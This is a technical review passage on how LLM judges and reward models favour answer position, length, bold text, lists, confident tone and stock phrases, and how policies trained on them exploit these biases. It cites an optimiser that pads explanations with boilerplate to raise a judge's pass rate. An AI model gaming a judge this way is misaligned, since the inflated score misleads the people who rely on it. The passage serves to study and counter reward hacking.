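There are hints that the order of answers can influence judges. *Tampered ML* (2026) gave judges a machine-learning experiment and a version with a planted flaw, and asked which was sound. The judges often answered correctly in only one order. In the order where the more capable models succeeded, their explanations identified the flaw more than 86% of the time, so they weren't just guessing. The researchers suspect that reading the flawed version first changes how the judge reads the other one, but say they have no clear explanation.

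The wording of the judge's instructions can also change its position bias. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026), a clause favouring the second slot cut a Qwen judge's position effect from 0.212 to 0.034, while a clause favouring the first raised a Gemma judge's from 0.098 to 0.142. Answers are part of the same prompt, so similar wording in an answer might also have some effect, though this is a guess.

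Other evidence suggests that the bias mostly does not depend on content. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found that when models chose between two texts, the order decided a median of 40% of items. Where the data allowed a comparison, the share was 42% when a model judged its own text and 41% otherwise.

The closest thing to a direct test is a training run with a judge known to favour answers by position. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained a pairwise judge of creative writing and then trained a policy against it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which supplied the judge's first examples, scored the answer shown first higher about 60% of the time. After fine-tuning on those examples, the new judge favoured the answer shown second instead. Reinforcement learning on pairs in both orders brought each position's share of wins back to about 50%, but the shares still swung from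 batch to batch, so the researchers gave less weight to correct verdicts for whichever position was winning too often.

The policy trained on this judge wrote shorter answers and praised its own work less than one trained on a scalar reward. Jia and colleagues don't describe any trick that depended on the order, but they also don't report testing for one. Developers could test for one with little extra work by recording the policy's win rate against a fixed older model separately for each slot and checking whether training improves one much more than the other. A pure slot bonus can also make the two improvements differ, so developers would need to compare them with the improvements that the bonus alone would produce.

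### Averaging, filtering and symmetric models

Random order is the fix that needs the fewest judge calls per comparison, just one. It gives the right average but adds noise. With a gap of 0.4 and no bias, the better answer's lead reaches two standard errors after about 100 verdicts. With b = 3, that takes about 2,900 verdicts in random order, but only about 560 if the judge sees every pair in both orders. Judging both orders doubles the calls per comparison, but here it needs only about a fifth as many calls in total for the same precision.

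Another approach is to estimate the bonus and subtract it, as *DIAL* (2026) does by adding an order effect to the Bradley-Terry formula. This would recover the original 0.599 exactly if b were constant. But GPT-4o-mini's order bias changes direction between datasets, which suggests that developers would have to re-estimate the bonus for each kind of task, and perhaps as the policy changes.

Correcting for order does not remove preferences that are independent of an answer's position. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) combined verdicts from both orders, but adding an irrelevant feature, such as a confident tone, to the losing answer still reversed about 35% of preferences.

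Discarding inconsistent verdicts may make such preferences matter more. This is an inference from the simple model, not an experimental result. Suppose a judge always picks the answer with the higher total, and the bonus for the first slot is b = 1. Correcting a small factual error adds 0.4 to an answer's total, and adding bold headings adds 1.5. The corrected answer wins in the first slot, where it leads by 1.4, but loses in the second, where it trails by 0.6, so the filter discards the pair. The answer with headings leads by 2.5 in the first slot and 0.5 in the second, so it wins both times and the filter keeps the pair. The policy therefore learns to add headings but not to correct the error.

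If a filter discards verdicts that change when the answers are shown in the opposite order, it generally keeps only pairs whose difference, as the judge scores it, is larger than the judge's position bias, b. Conspicuous differences in style are more likely to exceed b than small gains in quality. If the training loop then draws new pairs to replace the discarded ones, pairs with conspicuous differences in style fill the whole batch. Counting inconsistent verdicts as ties also leaves out the small gains, but it doesn't refill the batch.

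When the judge's verdicts are random, this sharp cutoff becomes a gradual bias towards large effects. If the verdicts follow the logistic formula independently and discarded pairs count as zero, the filter gives the same average signal as averaging both orders. The slot bonus still skews that signal towards large effects. Without a bonus, a feature worth 4 gets about five times the signal of one worth 0.4, and with b = 3 it gets about twenty times.

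How much is lost by discarding comparisons that change with answer order depends on the judge. *When the Judge Acts* (2026) used a vision-language model to select images and kept only the 46% of prompts on which it made the same choice in every order. The judge's gain over random selection was 0.047 on all prompts and 0.123 on those kept. These figures imply that the judge did no better than chance on the discarded prompts, so the filter lost little in this case.

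But a filter that drops reversed verdicts also concentrates the biases that swapping the answers doesn't remove. The judges studied by Awuni and colleagues favoured answers from their own model family by 0.067 when reversed verdicts counted as ties, and by 0.211 on the consistent pairs alone. If all judges and pairs were alike, removing the ties would have raised the figure only to about 0.15. Awuni and colleagues warn that the larger number isn't a corrected estimate, because the consistent pairs are a selected group, with more from Qwen than from Gemma. A training loop that used only those pairs would still be learning from that selected group.

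The reward in Writing-Zero is harsher than a filter. An answer gets +1 if it beats a randomly chosen answer to the same prompt in every vote, and −1 otherwise. If the votes include both display orders, the small correction in the example above gets the same −1 as a clear loss. Jia and colleagues leave open whether inconsistent verdicts should score 0 instead.

Some preference models avoid the problem through their architecture. The model in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) turns each answer separately into a list of numbers, then combines the two lists with a formula that changes sign when the lists are swapped. In the simplest case, with lists (p, q) and (r, s), the comparison score is proportional to ps − qr. Swapping the answers gives rq − sp, the same number with the opposite sign, and any answer scores zero against itself. Passing the score through σ gives an antisymmetric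 preference that can still form cycles.

Because this model scores each answer separately, a warning in one answer can't change the other's score. It also can't compare the two answers line by line, as an LLM judge can. If it has learned to overrate long answers, it will overrate them equally in either order.

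## How do preferences for length, format and tone enter the trained policy?

Preferences for length, format and tone enter the policy because it can exploit them on almost every prompt. The policy controls these features of its answers, though not the slot in which an answer appears. If the oracle slightly favours bold text, a policy that always uses bold gains a slight advantage on every prompt. In one experiment with a deliberately biased reward model, the share of answers containing bold text rose from 0.4% to 27% in three rounds of training. Answers also grow longer in self-play, though the oracle's preference for long answers may explain only part of the growth.

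Suppose a policy can improve its win rate in two ways. It can correct a factual error it makes on one prompt in twenty, and the oracle gives the corrected answer a 90% chance against the original. Or it can put key words in bold on every prompt, and the oracle gives the bold version a 60% chance. Averaged over all prompts, correcting the error adds 0.4 / 20 = 0.02 to the win rate, and bold text adds 0.10. Bold text therefore raises the win rate five times as much, even though correcting the error has four times the effect on the prompts where it occurs.

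Bold text is also easier to learn than factual accuracy, because every prompt pushes the policy toward the same few symbols, whereas each factual error needs its own correction. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Lists to Emojis* that training amplifies format preferences because changing the format is easier than improving the content.

### Which formats do judges favour?

Zhang and colleagues first compared winning and losing answers in existing datasets. In about 50,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena, the winners were longer (192 words against 160) and more often contained a list (39% against 32%). On AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with a fixed baseline's, 43% of winners and 17% of losers contained bold text. Better models may use more formatting, so these differences don't show that the formatting caused the wins.

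To isolate the effect, they collected 200 answers for each format, removed the format from a copy of each answer, and asked several models to choose between the two versions. A judge with no format preference would choose each version about half the time. The table gives the formatted version's win rate for three of the models, counting ties as half a win.

| Format | GPT-4 Turbo | Pairwise preference model | Bradley-Terry reward model |
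|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 89.5% | 97.0% | 95.5% |
| List | 75.8% | 93.5% | 68.5% |
| Emoji | 86.8% | 70.5% | 15.0% |
| Exclamation mark | 80.5% | 64.3% | 28.5% |
| Link | 87.3% | 84.8% | 64.5% |
| Affirmative opening, such as "Sure" | 88.8% | 47.8% | 59.5% |

The preferences differ enough between oracles that the choice of oracle would affect a policy's style. A policy trained on GPT-4's verdicts would tend to add emojis, while one trained on this reward model would tend to drop them.

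Formatting can also outweigh content. Zhang and colleagues describe two answers to a trigonometry question that reached the same correct result. GPT-4 preferred the more rigorous answer but switched to the other after they added bold text to it.

### How few labels does it take?

The Bradley-Terry model in the table was trained on 700,000 comparisons. Bold text appeared in only 2.4% of the preferred answers and 1.7% of the others, so about 58% of the answers with bold text were preferred. The trained model nevertheless scored the bold version higher in 95.5% of the test pairs.

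The two versions in a test pair have the same content, so even a tiny bonus for bold text decides the outcome, which can explain the jump from 58% to 95.5%. The 95.5% therefore shows that the bonus is consistent, but not how large it is. Many training loops keep only the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked answers to each prompt, so a small, consistent bonus can also affect which answers are kept when they are otherwise about equal.

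Zhang and colleagues then tested how much biased data it takes to create such a preference. They started with 71,600 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a dataset that GPT-4 had scored, and removed the examples that contained the format. They then added a few pairs in which the formatted version beat an otherwise identical plain one, and trained a new reward model on the combined data.

| Biased pairs added | Bold version wins | List version wins |
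|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

If the percentages refer to the 71,600 comparisons, 0.7% is about 500 pairs. Those pairs are the dataset's only direct evidence about the format, because the researchers had removed the rest. The experiment shows that a few labels can determine a format preference when the other data contain no direct evidence about it, but not that 1% of the labels can outweigh the other 99%. Still, bold text is rare enough in the 700,000-comparison collection that a few hundred careless labels could matter.

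### From the oracle to the policy

Best-of-n sampling is the mildest way to optimise against a biased reward model. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model with 0.7% bold-biased and 1.4% list-biased pairs, then used it to choose among answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already used a lot of formatting. Choosing the highest-scoring of 256 answers raised the share with bold text from 42.8% to 51.9% and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%.

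Training had a larger effect. For this they used a starting model that rarely wrote bold text, and compared three methods with the same biased reward model:

- Offline DPO sampled answers from the starting model to all 60,000 prompts and trained on them.
- Iterative DPO split the prompts into three rounds. In each round the latest policy wrote new answers, and the reward model picked the best and worst.
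- PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, also trained on answers from the current policy.

| Policy | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4% | 27.0% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% |

A rough calculation shows why fresh answers matter. Suppose every prompt has the same chance of an answer with bold text, and the policy samples five answers to each. At the starting rate, only about 2% of prompts produce any bold answer, so the reward model can favour one only on those prompts. Once the rate is 4.2%, about 19% of prompts produce one, and at 26.9% about 79% do. Each round of iterative DPO therefore increases the share of prompts on which the reward model can favour a bold answer, while offline DPO keeps using the answers from the start.

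This can also happen without anyone planting the bias. Zhang and colleagues measured a policy that an earlier project had trained from the same starting model using iterative DPO, with a different reward model and more preference data. That policy used bold text in 41.5% of its answers.

All of these policies trained on scalar reward models, but the loop is nearly the same as the practical version of DNO, and it resets the reference policy every round, as SPPO does. The pairwise model in the first table also had strong format preferences, so there is little reason to expect a pairwise oracle to prevent this. However, Zhang and colleagues didn't train a policy on that model.

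### How much longer do answers get in self-play?

Researchers noticed the preference for length first. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) credits Singhal and colleagues (2023) and Park and colleagues (2024) with documenting it in RLHF and DPO. It also appears in game-theoretic training. Nash-EMA's replies grew longer, as described earlier, and Wu and colleagues report answer lengths for each round of SPPO. They trained Mistral-7B with three losses, using PairRM as the oracle each time, and measured average length in characters on AlpacaEval.

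| Loss | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | 1,676 | 1,855 | 2,019 | 2,163 |
| DPO | 1,676 | 1,723 | 2,028 | 2,189 |
| IPO | 1,676 | 1,693 | 2,660 | 2,760 |

SPPO's answers became 29% longer (only 9% with Llama-3-8B as the starting model), and IPO's became 65% longer. PairRM rated the final IPO policy above the final SPPO policy, but GPT-4 rated it well below. Wu and colleagues conclude that IPO exploited PairRM's preference for length.

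Another of their results complicates this explanation. When PairRM picked the best of 16 answers from the starting model, its picks averaged 1,529 characters, shorter than that model's usual answer. Its picks from the SPPO policies were only 11 to 46 characters longer than usual. An oracle with a strong preference for length should have picked much longer answers. PairRM may favour longer answers only when the difference in length is large, or some of the growth may come from the loss functions, which sum log ratios over all of an answer's tokens. When the winner is longer, training can build up the target gap over more tokens. The large difference between DPO and IPO, which shared an oracle, also suggests that the loss matters.

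Wu and colleagues also ran SPPO with win rates estimated from two answers per prompt instead of five. The final answers were about 200 characters shorter. The raw win rate was 2.8 points lower, but the difference was only 0.3 points after correcting for length, so most of the raw difference seems to come from the judge's preference for longer answers.

DNO's answers grew more abruptly. On the training prompts, they averaged 162 words at the start, 671 after one round and 361 after two. The jump occurred even though GPT-4 Turbo rated the answers with a rubric that included conciseness. Part of the growth may be imitation, since GPT-4 Turbo was also the teacher and its AlpacaEval answers are long. In a run with ten times as many prompts, the first round raised the raw AlpacaEval win rate from 7.0% to 10.7%, while the length-corrected rate fell from 10.8% to 9.0%.

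Newer oracles may not push policies towards longer answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) asked reward models to choose between correct and incorrect solutions to school maths problems, with verbose versions at least two or three times as long as the concise ones. An older model, based like PairRM on the DeBERTa family of language models, chose correctly 84% of the time when the correct solution was verbose and 50% when it was concise. All four newer models did better when the correct solution was concise. AllenAI's 8-billion-parameter model, for example, scored 81% when it was concise and 56% when it was verbose. A policy trained on such a model might learn to be too brief on problems like these.

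### What does length-controlled win rate remove?

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the length correction. AlpacaEval uses 805 instructions, with GPT-4 Turbo as both the judge and the baseline. Prompting GPT-4 Turbo to answer in as much detail as possible raised its win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50% to 64.3%, while prompting it to be concise lowered the rate to 22.9%.

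They therefore estimate what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. First they fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

P(model wins) = σ(M + φ × tanh(Δ / s) + I)

M is the general difference in quality between the model and the baseline. Δ is the difference in length between their responses to a given instruction, s is the standard deviation of those differences, and φ is how much length affects the judge's preference. The tanh function levels off, so making a long response even longer has little further effect on the predicted preference. The term I accounts for some instructions being harder than others. The length-controlled win rate is the average of the predicted win rates with the length term set to zero.

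Suppose M and I are zero, φ is 0.8 and the model's answers are always longer by s. The raw win rate is σ(0.8 × 0.76), or about 65%, and the length-controlled win rate is 50%. In the real data, the correction narrowed the range of GPT-4 Turbo's win rates under the different instructions to 41.9%–51.6%. It also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although the evidence for this improvement is modest (p = 0.07).

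Over three rounds of SPPO, the Mistral policy's raw win rate rose by 16 points and its length-controlled win rate by 11, so by this measure length doesn't account for most of the improvement.

But the regression has no term for bold text, lists or tone, so if the judge favours them, the benefit ends up in M and is counted as quality. The length-controlled win rate of Zhang and colleagues' iterative DPO policy rose from 10.2% to 33.1% while its use of bold text rose about seventyfold. Its score on school maths rose from 76.9 to 80.5, and its score on a coding test slipped from 63.4 to 62.8. The policy may well have become more helpful in ways that these tests miss, but the win rate can't separate that from the effect of formatting. Dubois and colleagues point out that developers could add other features to the regression in the same way.

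Length-controlled win rates also remain somewhat sensitive to length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) moved one model's rate between 23% and 29% just by asking for different lengths. That isn't necessarily a flaw, because a short answer may leave out something useful, which the judge should penalise.

A developer can also exploit the length correction. They could cut most answers to a few characters and keep only those that are much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression would then attribute the losses to length and predict a high win rate at equal length. Dubois and colleagues tried this with GPT-4 answers. The altered answers had a raw win rate of 3.7%, which the plain regression raised to 25.9%. Penalising large values of the length coefficient φ reduced this to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw figure.

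### Confidence and flattery

Formatting is easy to measure. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts exclamation marks, paragraph breaks and the double asterisks that produce bold text. Tone is harder to measure, and it can change when developers try to fix something else.

Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares each answer's reward with those of other answers to the same prompt. The reward was a scalar reward model's score minus λ points per 100 tokens. Raising λ from 0 to 8 shortened the average answer from 204 to 170 tokens. The Llama model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, but its accuracy fell from 56% to 41% on trivia questions and didn't change on a multiple-choice test.

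They interpret this as optimisation pressure moving from length to confidence. Without the length penalty, confidence stayed at its original level, so the reward model alone hadn't made the policy sound more confident. A simpler explanation is that hedging adds tokens. At λ = 8, deleting a ten-token caveat reduces the length penalty by 0.8 points, whether or not the reader needed the caveat.

Sycophancy could be linked to length in a similar way. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Responses that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't. A length penalty might therefore encourage a policy to agree with its users, but sycophancy did not change significantly in the GRPO experiment.

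There is little direct evidence about flattery in pairwise training. Jia and colleagues did find a drop in self-praise in their creative-writing policy, which is mildly encouraging.

### Stock phrases and the judge's own style

A judge may also reward particular words. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an AI agent that reviewed contract clauses and explained what was wrong with them. An LLM judge checked whether each explanation matched a human reviewer's, and a second LLM, the optimiser, rewrote the agent's instructions to raise its score. The judge heavily weighted certain standard terms and failed at least one correct explanation because it left out an expected phrase.

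The optimiser found this weakness on its own, rewriting the instructions so that every explanation opened with boilerplate full of the judge's preferred vocabulary. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the agent's precision in finding defects did not change. The optimiser changed a prompt rather than a model's parameters, and the judge compared each explanation with a reference answer rather than a rival's. Wahi's test sets were also small, with between 9 and 100 cases. Still, boilerplate is attractive for the same reasons as bold text, because it takes almost no effort to add and works on every case.

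A judge's preference for its own writing is a broader version of the same problem. Dubois and colleagues had three models judge AlpacaEval, always with GPT-4 Turbo's answers as the baseline. Claude 3 Opus gave itself a win rate of 43.3%, while GPT-4 Turbo gave it 40.4%. Claude scored the other three models an average of 5.6 points lower than GPT-4 Turbo did, so relative to them it favoured itself by about 8.5 points. The same calculation for Mistral Large gives about 6 points. Claude and Mistral Large still preferred GPT-4 Turbo's answers to their own.

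In self-play, the policy writes both answers, but the judge can still favour whichever reads more like its own writing, and training would then make such answers more common. This is an inference, because the AlpacaEval figures involve no training. The effect would be hard to detect in DNO, where GPT-4 Turbo supplied the teacher's answers, the training ratings and the final evaluation.

### When is a style preference an error?

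People like some of these features too. Answers with bold text won 63% of the time in human votes in Chatbot Arena, compared with 72% when GPT-4 judged AlpacaEval. Answers with lists won 55% of the time in both. Winning answers were 20% longer than losing ones with human voters and 36% longer with GPT-4. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people don't share GPT-4's preference for emojis and links, although the human votes also slightly favour answers that contain them. The two datasets contain different prompts and models, so only the larger differences are informative.

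The oracle is clearly wrong if it gives a feature more weight than people do. The Chatbot Arena correlation suggests that GPT-4 did this with length. Arena voters also tend to choose longer answers, but removing the whole effect of length from GPT-4's verdicts brought its rankings closer to theirs.

An oracle can also match people's preferences on average but apply them in the wrong contexts. A list suits a question about which documents to bring to an appointment but not a request for a condolence letter. If the preference model has learned only that people generally prefer lists, the policy will use them in both responses.

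Training exaggerates users' preferences even when the oracle is accurate for each prompt. Suppose 55% of users prefer a list on some prompt, the oracle gives that probability, and there is no KL penalty. The equilibrium policy then always gives a list, so the other 45% never get the answer they prefer. Maximising a Bradley-Terry reward has the same result, so the problem is not specific to game-theoretic training.

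Developers could measure the error directly by showing people pairs of the policy's answers that differ in only one feature. Zhang and colleagues built pairs like these but showed them only to models. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold text about nine times in ten, but we don't know how often people would have chosen it.

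## Is a comparison harder to game than a score?

Style sways an LLM judge's comparisons more easily than its scores, but policies trained on comparisons have mostly turned out better than policies trained on the same judge's scores. The first finding comes from tests of judges that involved no policy training. Both findings can hold if a judge notices smaller differences in both quality and tone when it sees two answers side by side. Most of the gain in training seems to come from having the judge compare answers. Converting its scores into ranks or win rates instead has helped less, though it did reduce exploitation in one experiment with images.

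### What a confident tone does to a verdict

Tripathi and colleagues found that rewriting the losing answer in a different style reversed about 35% of comparisons, but only 9% of preferences when the same judges scored each answer separately from 1 to 7. The pairs of answers came from MT-Bench, which has 80 questions with answers from six chatbots. After each judge picked the answer it preferred, another model rewrote the losing one to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering, with instructions to leave the facts alone, and the judge chose again.

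Ties were measured on a second dataset of 400 prompts adapted from the instruction-following test IFEval. Each prompt sets three formatting rules that a program can check. Both answers in a pair followed all three rules and differed only in style. The judges were told to consider only the rules, so every pair should have tied.

| Judge | Comparisons reversed | Score preferences reversed | Ties when comparing | Equal scores |
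|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.8% | 9.3% | 2.4% | 84.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.8% | 8.8% | 3.2% | 93.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 38.0% | 10.2% | 6.5% | 86.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 32.3% | 8.9% | 7.3% | 88.0% |

Part of the gap comes from the coarseness of the scoring scale. Suppose a judge's impressions of two answers are 5.2 and 5.0, and a confident tone adds 0.3 to the second. If scores are rounded to whole numbers, both answers get a 5 with or without the confident tone, but in a comparison the tone switches the judge's choice from the first answer to the second. Confidence therefore reverses fewer preferences on a coarse scale, even if the judge likes it just as much.

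Rounding scores to whole numbers wouldn't stop a policy from learning to sound confident during training, though. If the judge's unrounded scores are spread evenly between whole numbers, a 0.3-point bonus for a confident tone lifts 30% of answers to the next score and leaves the rest unchanged. The average gain is still 0.3 points, so training still favours that tone.

Rounding also can't explain another result from Tripathi and colleagues. They paired an answer that followed all three formatting rules with one that broke one, two or three of them, and made only the worse answer assertive. The two large judges became much less accurate at comparing the answers, especially when the worse one broke only one or two rules, but their scores ranked the answers about as accurately as before. If the comparisons and scores reflected the same impressions of the answers, a tone strong enough to reverse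 a comparison would also have stopped the better answer from scoring higher. So tone seems to carry more weight, relative to the rules, when the judge sees both answers at once.

A comparison also has only two main outcomes, so a judge can easily be right for a bad reason. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) found that 20–30% of correct verdicts from leading pairwise judges came with flawed critiques.

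Tripathi and colleagues came closest to testing an optimised policy when they rewrote the answers of the three lowest-ranked chatbots on a leaderboard in a more assertive tone. The chatbots climbed sharply in a ranking based on comparisons and moved less in one based on scores. But the researchers already knew the trick and applied it themselves, so the test doesn't show whether a policy would find it on its own, or how that policy would fare against rivals that had found it too.

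### Win rates in place of scores

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, did train policies, and they found less exploitation with comparisons. They worked with an image generator, FLUX.1-dev, and first trained it on scores with GRPO. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of G images and turns each image's score r_i into an advantage, which sets how strongly training makes that image more or less likely:

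A_i = (r_i − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

With a scoring model called UnifiedReward, the scores kept rising while the images became unnaturally dark. With another, HPSv2, the images became oversaturated, and their quality collapsed around step 160.

Pref-GRPO uses win rates instead. A preference model compares every pair of images in the group, and each image's reward is the share of the others that it beats:

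w_i = (number of other images that image i beats) / (G − 1)

GRPO then normalises w_i the same way it normalised r_i. All the images come from the current policy, so this is a form of self-play. On average, w_i is the image's win rate against that policy. In the published samples, images from the model trained this way kept their normal brightness and colour.

But Pref-GRPO also changed the judge, because its preference model is a version of UnifiedReward that reasons before choosing between two images. To separate the effect of the judge from that of the objective, Wang and colleagues ran a third version. They kept the original UnifiedReward scores, counted one image as beating another if its score was higher, and trained on the resulting win rates. The drift towards dark images became much weaker, although the scores came from the same model.

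The table gives results on UniGenBench and GenEval, two tests of whether images match their prompts, and the average UnifiedReward score.

| Training signal | UniGenBench | GenEval | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 61.3 | 62.9 | 3.04 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.6 | 67.3 | 3.14 |
| Win rates from those scores | 64.3 | 68.1 | 3.20 |
| Win rates from real comparisons | 69.5 | 70.5 | 3.26 |

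Turning scores into win rates added only 0.7 points on UniGenBench, while switching to a judge that compares images added another 5.1. The UnifiedReward results are odd, because a policy that had exploited UnifiedReward should get an especially high score from it, but the policy trained directly on those scores did worst of the three trained policies. Perhaps Wang and colleagues evaluated it before the drift became severe. The evidence for less hacking is mostly in sample images, since their tables include no measure of brightness or saturation.

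### Does dividing by a small spread explain it?

Wang and colleagues attribute the hacking to dividing by the standard deviation. A scoring model often gives nearly identical scores to similar images, so the standard deviation is tiny and dividing by it turns trivial gaps into large advantages. They argue that win rates avoid this by spreading out between 0 and 1. But GRPO divides the win rates by their standard deviation too, which cancels the extra spread.

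Two groups of four images show the effect.

| Score | Advantage from scores | Advantage from win rates |
|---|---|---|
| **Group 1** | | |
| 3.01 | −1.34 | −1.34 |
| 3.02 | −0.45 | −0.45 |
| 3.03 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 3.04 | 1.34 | 1.34 |
| **Group 2** | | |
| 3.01 | −0.66 | −1.34 |
| 3.02 | −0.58 | −0.45 |
| 3.03 | −0.49 | 0.45 |
| 3.30 | 1.73 | 1.34 |

Group 1 has the tightly clustered scores that the explanation is about, and the two methods give it identical advantages. In group 2, win rates reduce the top image's advantage from 1.73 to 1.34. But they make the difference in advantage between the images scoring 3.01 and 3.02 about eleven times as large, although that gap in scores is trivial. They also change the third image's advantage from negative to positive. Win rates therefore limit the effect of outliers and can inflate small gaps, but they never change which of two images gets the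 higher advantage.

The limit on outliers matters more in larger groups. With scores, the highest possible advantage in a group of size G is √(G − 1), which is 2.65 for a group of eight. With win rates and no ties, it is √(3(G − 1)/(G + 1)), which is 1.53 for a group of eight and never exceeds 1.73 for any group size.

This could slow a drift towards dark images. Suppose one image in eight is unusually dark and UnifiedReward overrates it by a wide margin. Scores then push the policy towards dark images 1.7 times as hard as win rates do. Once half the images are dark, the difference mostly disappears: dark images have an average advantage of about 1 under scores and 0.87 under win rates. So win rates might delay the drift without preventing it, and they would slow the spread of a rare, genuine improvement just as much. Wang and colleagues didn't test this explanation or report how far each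 policy had moved from the starting model, which could account for part of the difference.

### Ranking a reward model's scores on text

In *GOPO*, Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026) made nearly the same change for text. Their method ranks eight answers by a scalar reward model's scores, then assigns evenly spaced advantages from 2 for the best to −2 for the worst, which are about 1.3 times the win-rate advantages. They trained Qwen3 policies with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on summarisation and chat. GPT-5 then compared each policy with one trained by ordinary GRPO for the same number of steps. The policies trained on ranks won 46% to 62% of these comparisons, usually a little over half.

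Training on ranks also raised the reward model's own scores faster and moved the policy away from its starting point faster, partly because the advantages were larger. These results don't suggest that ranks work by restraining the policy.

Comparing policies at the same reward is more useful. The rank-trained policies reached ordinary GRPO's final validation reward in roughly half the steps. At that point, GPT-5 preferred them to the final GRPO policies 50% to 53% of the time across five experiments, so quality at a given reward was about the same. Ranking sped up the optimisation, but there's no sign that it made the reward model harder to exploit.

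The image and text results don't necessarily conflict. UnifiedReward may have produced more extreme scores than the text reward model, in which case using win rates to limit their effect would have made more difference. But the text experiments are a reason not to treat win rates as a general defence.

### Asking the same judge to compare

Other experiments change what the judge does. In *MatrixReward*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 2,560 prompts with several kinds of reward, all from the same judge, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Each prompt had its own rubric of three to five criteria.

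| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 | WildBench | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One overall score (GRPO) | 63.9 | 33.1 | 60.2 | 62.0 |
| Ranks of rubric scores (GOPO) | 62.6 | 31.5 | 59.5 | 60.5 |
| Ranks from comparisons | 83.1 | 40.9 | 60.4 | 61.6 |
| Win rates from comparisons | 83.6 | 40.0 | 60.6 | 63.0 |
| MatrixReward with scores | 72.3 | 36.9 | 60.4 | 61.8 |
| MatrixReward with comparisons | 85.4 | 41.2 | 61.8 | 63.7 |

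The MatrixReward rows are the cleanest test because they differ only in whether the judge scored the answers or compared them. In both, the judge assessed the answers on each criterion separately, and the same formula combined the results into a reward.

Asking the judge to compare answers helped, while ranking its scores did not. With comparisons, training on the ranks alone worked about as well as training on the win rates. So most of the gain came from having the judge compare answers instead of scoring them, and little came from how training scaled the results.

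But the gain is very uneven across the tests. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard compare each answer with a baseline model's answer, while WildBench and WritingBench score each answer by itself. Switching from one overall score to win rates added 20 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 7 on Arena-Hard, but only about 0.4 on WildBench and 1 on WritingBench. In a smaller experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, the gain was 31 points on AlpacaEval 2 and less than 1 on WildBench.

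The policy may have learned a style that sways this judge's comparisons, as an assertive tone swayed the judges in Tripathi and colleagues' study. Or its answers may have improved in ways that a coarse score misses. Shen and colleagues used the training judge for all four tests and don't report the length or tone of the answers in their tables, so the results fit both explanations.

### A separate evaluator and questions with known answers

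In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence that some of the gain is real. They trained two 8-billion-parameter reward models on the same human comparisons. One was an ordinary scalar model, and the other was a judge that writes out its reasoning before picking the better of two answers. The judge also learned from people's written explanations. They turned its verdicts into rewards in several ways and trained Llama-3.1-8B policies on them. GPT-5 judged AlpacaEval 2, with the length correction described earlier.

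| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | WildBench | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 33.2 | 49.8 | 42.0 |
| Probability of beating one reference answer | 35.8 | 48.3 | 41.2 |
| Wins against the seven other answers in the group | 38.7 | 56.6 | 46.4 |
| Wins against eight fixed answers | 39.4 | 58.1 | 47.8 |

Counting wins helped on WildBench, which scores answers one at a time, and on MATH-500, a set of math problems with known answers, where a persuasive tone doesn't raise the score. So these policies can't have learned only how to sway a judge.

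In the table, a single comparison did little better than the scalar model and was slightly worse on two of the tests, so the results don't show that a comparison is better than a score in itself. When the judge reasons first, its final probability is usually close to 0 or 1, so comparing an answer with one reference gives little more than a yes or no. Seven or eight comparisons give a much finer reward but take more computation. Wang, Zhu and colleagues also kept the checkpoint that did best on a validation set judged by GPT-4o, which is sensible but would hide any decline later in training.

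In the last row, the eight answers used for comparison came from a reference policy and stayed the same throughout training, so an answer's win count was a score from 0 to 8. Training on this score worked at least as well as training against answers from the current policy. In this experiment, the benefit came from using several comparisons and didn't depend on the opponent changing during training.

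In the experiments of Munos and colleagues, training against a fixed opponent may have stalled for lack of signal. GRPO may reduce that problem by dividing by the group's standard deviation, which magnifies the remaining differences, although Wang, Li and colleagues blame this same division for hacking.

### What happens with more training?

*Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared rewards at two points in training. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B, searched the web and wrote long research reports. Qwen2.5-72B was the judge in every run and also evaluated the results. The starting model scored 32.1.

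| Reward | After 600 steps | After 1,100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score (GRPO) | 38.6 | 32.1 |
| One overall score (Dr. GRPO) | 36.0 | 37.4 |
| Rubric scores (GRPO) | 42.8 | 41.2 |
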